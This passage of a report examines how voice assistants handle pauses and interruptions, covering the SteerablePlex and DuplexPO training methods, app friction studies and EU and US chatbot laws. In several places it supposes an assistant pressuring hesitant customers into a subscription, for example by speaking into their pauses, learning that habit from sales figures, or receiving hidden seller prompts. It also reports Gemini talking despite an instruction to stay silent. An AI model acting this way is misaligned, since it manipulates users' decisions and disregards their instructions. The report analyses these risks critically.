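Gemini's results also varied greatly with the situation. When instructed to listen silently, it did so in 20 of 24 cases where the user paused to think without saying so, and in 8 of 24 where the user was dictating something like a phone number in chunks. It stayed silent in only 2 of 24 cases where the user had first said something to keep the floor, such as "hang on a second". Gemini may have treated "hang on" as a remark that called for a polite reply. A brief "take your time" does little harm, but it still goes against the instruction to stay silent.

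These results suggest that someone who needs long silences should choose a system that is quiet by default, because asking a talkative one to be patient may not change much. Tang and colleagues didn't test GPT-Live, which may respond better to such requests.

### Giving the model instructions while it talks

A system prompt can also lose its influence as a conversation gets longer. *SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that sends a model new instructions during the conversation. An "actor" based on PersonaPlex listens and speaks, while a "director", a text model, follows a running transcript of both sides.

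1. Every two seconds, the director updates its record of which goals the conversation has met.
2. It drafts a short instruction, such as "Ask for a latte," and chooses whether to send it, hold it back or send nothing.
3. If the director sends it, the software inserts the instruction into the actor's text stream between two markers. The conversation's clock stops during the insertion, so the actor doesn't miss any of the other person's speech.
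4. The actor continues talking or listening, with the instruction now part of its history.

Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training favours those that score best. If they had rewarded the actor only for carrying out instructions, it could have learned to blurt out the required words, or to keep talking over the other person until it had said them. They therefore added a reward for natural conversation and four for turn-taking. One of the four penalises talking over the other person, leaving out short murmurs:

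> penalty = max(0, overlapping speech ÷ all the model's speech − 0.10)

A model that talks for ten seconds, three of them over the other person, gets a penalty of 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. It also gets a penalty for starting a remark longer than a second during the other person's pause. Training compares eight continuations of the same conversation and rescales each reward by how much it varies among the eight before combining the rewards, so that the most variable one doesn't dominate.

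The table compares PersonaPlex with two versions of SteerablePlex. The general version was trained on ordinary phone calls with single instructions added, and the specialised version on scripts like those in the main test.

| Model | Took over in synthetic pauses | Took over in pauses from real conversations | Replied when interrupted | Delay after a normal turn (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 64.2% | 71.8% | 93.5% | 0.02 |
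| SteerablePlex, general | 39.4% | 50.0% | 100% | 0.16 |
| SteerablePlex, specialised | 36.5% | 41.7% | 100% | 0.20 |

So training can make the AI less likely to take over when the user pauses, while delaying each reply by less than a fifth of a second. But the specialised version still took over in about four pauses out of ten, which is far too many for a user who is trying to refuse something.

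Zheng and colleagues built SteerablePlex to play the user in tests of other voice systems. The main test therefore measured whether SteerablePlex could complete four goals in the right order during a two-minute call. Across 200 scenarios, the specialised version did better than GPT-Realtime at completing the goals and keeping them in order, and its advantage held on the 20 scenarios left out of its training. The general version followed individual instructions but rarely completed the whole sequence in order.

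A director could also protect a refusal by inserting "Wait for an answer, and accept a no" before the assistant offered the nine-pound meal plan. It would have to do this in advance, because a director that checked every two seconds would catch a 0.8-second hesitation only two times in five, and would then need time to write the instruction. But a seller could just as easily insert "Mention the free month." The customer wouldn't hear either instruction, though an auditor could inspect them if they were logged.

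Sending instructions too often may itself make a system less likely to reply when the user interrupts. In KAME, another system that Zheng and colleagues tested, a text model steers the voice continuously, and KAME replied to only 82 to 85 per cent of interruptions. It isn't built on PersonaPlex, though, so the steering may not be the only reason.

### Rewarding better timing

DuplexPO, a training method from July 2026, targets only timing. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* that developers should train a model's timing separately from what it says. Recordings of casual chat contain good examples of timing, but a model that learns to copy everything in them may become a worse assistant.

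They began with a model that could already follow instructions. From recorded conversations, they selected short stretches around the moments when someone took a turn, murmured or interrupted. The model produced several continuations of each stretch, and a formula scored their timing in four ways:

- *Starting a turn:* up to 1 point for starting when the person in the recording did, and less for starting earlier or later.
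- *Murmuring:* up to 1 point for making a sound when the listener in the recording murmured, and less for making it further away.
- *Yielding:* no penalty for stopping soon after the user cuts in, then a growing penalty, down to −1, for talking on.
- *Other faults:* a penalty, down to −1, for patterns on a list of unwanted behaviour.

Each score has its own weight, so a developer who cares most about letting users stop the AI could give yielding more weight.

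The next table compares the original model, a version trained in the ordinary way on the recorded conversations, and DuplexPO. The first two result columns come from phone calls, and the others from spoken requests with hesitations and corrections.

| Version | Average error in starting (seconds) | Ended its turn in time | Started while the user was speaking | Gave way before the user resumed | Delay before replying (seconds) |
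|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 92.1% | 8% | 64.8% | 7.33 |
| Ordinary training | 1.14 | 78.9% | 4% | 93.3% | 14.24 |
| DuplexPO | 0.69 | 98.7% | 5% | 100% | 0.24 |

Ordinary training made the model cautious and extremely slow, whereas DuplexPO made it quick and good at giving way. Its scores also rose slightly on all eight tests of knowledge, instruction following, speech understanding and reasoning. Gemini 3.0 Pro rated DuplexPO's timing better than the original model's in 76.9 per cent of blind comparisons based on the phone calls. Li and colleagues link this to a better user experience, but an AI judge's ratings of timed transcripts are weak evidence of how people would feel.

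DuplexPO's count of interruptions leaves out replies that began during the user's own pauses. A model could therefore start talking in the half-second after the cook said "seven", fall silent just before "No", and still score perfectly on both interrupting and yielding. The results are good evidence that training can make a model stop sooner, but they don't show that the model leaves people time to think.

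The four scores also don't depend on whether the model makes the correction it stopped for. To protect refusals, a developer could add a reward for staying silent after an offer. That would probably require recordings of people turning offers down, since the training calls were mostly casual conversation.

### Pauses and reminders

Developers can also slow a conversation down on purpose. An assistant could wait ten seconds after naming a price before it accepts an answer, or suggest a break after an hour. Most of the useful evidence on such friction comes from phone apps.

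In 2023, David Grüning and colleagues studied one sec, an app that makes people wait briefly when they open a distracting app and then gives them the option to back out. Users backed out 36 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment comparing the parts of this design, the option to back out had the strongest effect. For the meal plan, this suggests that a pause would work better after "Yes, no, or leave it for now?" than after "Shall I switch it on?"

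*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder after an interval the user sets, such as ten minutes on Instagram. The app reduced social media use by about 29 minutes a day. Participants liked being able to customise the reminders, which may partly explain why they didn't just dismiss them.

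Other reminders work less well. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine*, a review, found that vibrations and signs worked but that people might ignore them over time. Friction helped reduce screen use, but some people found it annoying and complied less. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* also warns that too strong a nudge makes a product harder to use.

These findings support letting users choose their own pauses, but they mostly concern how long people use their phones. Someone who spends less time on Instagram hasn't necessarily made a better decision about a subscription. In a spoken conversation, a caller who hears ten seconds of silence may also think the line has gone dead, so the assistant would need to say something like "Take a moment, I'll wait," and then wait.

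Regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human are more controversial. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, published in February 2026. They argue that reminders are unlikely to do much for people who deliberately chose to talk to a chatbot, and could increase the distress of someone who is already isolated. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that people may confide in a chatbot because they believe it won't judge or tease them. They did not test these claims, and they accept that well-timed reminders may be useful in some contexts. Their objection doesn't apply to reminders that only suggest a break.

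### What the law requires

The most relevant rules come from the EU, New York and California.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 | Bans certain manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious |
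| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Operators must tell users that they aren't talking to a human at the start (no more than once a day is necessary) and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |

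In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, including some duties to mark AI-generated content, but not Article 50(1).

None of these four rules mentions interruption, the length of a pause or overlapping speech. The EU ban comes closest to covering them because it applies to techniques in general. It applies only if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that spoke whenever a customer hesitated might meet the first two conditions, but the loss of nine euros a month probably wouldn't count as significant harm. The ban covers a technique's effects as well as its aims, so it might apply to a model that learned such a habit from sales figures. However, this is open to dispute because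 the text refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques.

The disclosure duty helps people who might mistake a murmuring voice on the phone for a human. The cook already knows the assistant is an AI, so the duty doesn't make it easier to refuse the meal plan.

The three-hour reminders would rarely affect ordinary voice use, even if ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for about six minutes a day. ChatGPT's Go and Plus plans allow three hours of Live conversation in any 24 hours, so a subscriber would reach the limit just as the first reminder was due. New York lets operators give the reminder aloud but doesn't require the chatbot to let the user finish speaking first, so the reminder could interrupt the user.

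Both state laws also exclude systems that businesses use only for customer service, so a meal-plan seller's phone agent would probably be exempt. California also exempts some stand-alone voice-activated speakers, provided they don't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce responses likely to stir emotions. OpenAI's planned speaker may not qualify for that exemption, since it will reportedly learn more about its user over time. Lawmakers elsewhere are also focusing on companionship and children, the subjects of JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature.

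Older consumer law does more to protect reflection. In the EU, people generally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance, which would usually let someone cancel a meal plan they agreed to in a hurry. The right doesn't cover catering for a specific date, so a diner couldn't use it to recover a restaurant deposit.

### Who bears the cost of friction

Added friction can remove the reason for using voice, and it most burdens people who have few other options. Someone with limited use of their hands may not be able to hold down a push-to-talk button, and may need help to tap "Approve" on a screen. A safeguard meant to keep that person in control would then give some of it to a carer. Removing a familiar mode can also hurt users. In *Concern*, a forum thread about OpenAI's earlier plan to retire Standard voice, one person complained about the effect on users who rely on accessibility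 technology. A forum post can't show how common the problem is, but a company could find out by asking disabled users before it removes a mode.

It is best to add friction only where a mistake would be serious. Suppose a ten-minute call contains 40 replies and one payment. An extra half-second before every reply would add 20 seconds and make the whole conversation feel slow, while a five-second pause before the payment would interrupt it only once.

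This reply depends on who decides which moments are important. A seller has a reason to treat £9 a month as trivial, although it comes to £108 a year. Users could set the rule themselves, as they did in the Wellspent trial. The cook might want a pause before any new subscription but none before reordering flour. Developers could start with a short list of actions that always require a pause, such as spending money, sending a message or sharing personal details.

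People who can't easily use a screen also need a way to approve those actions by voice, using a phrase that nobody says by accident, such as "pay forty pounds" rather than "mm-hm".
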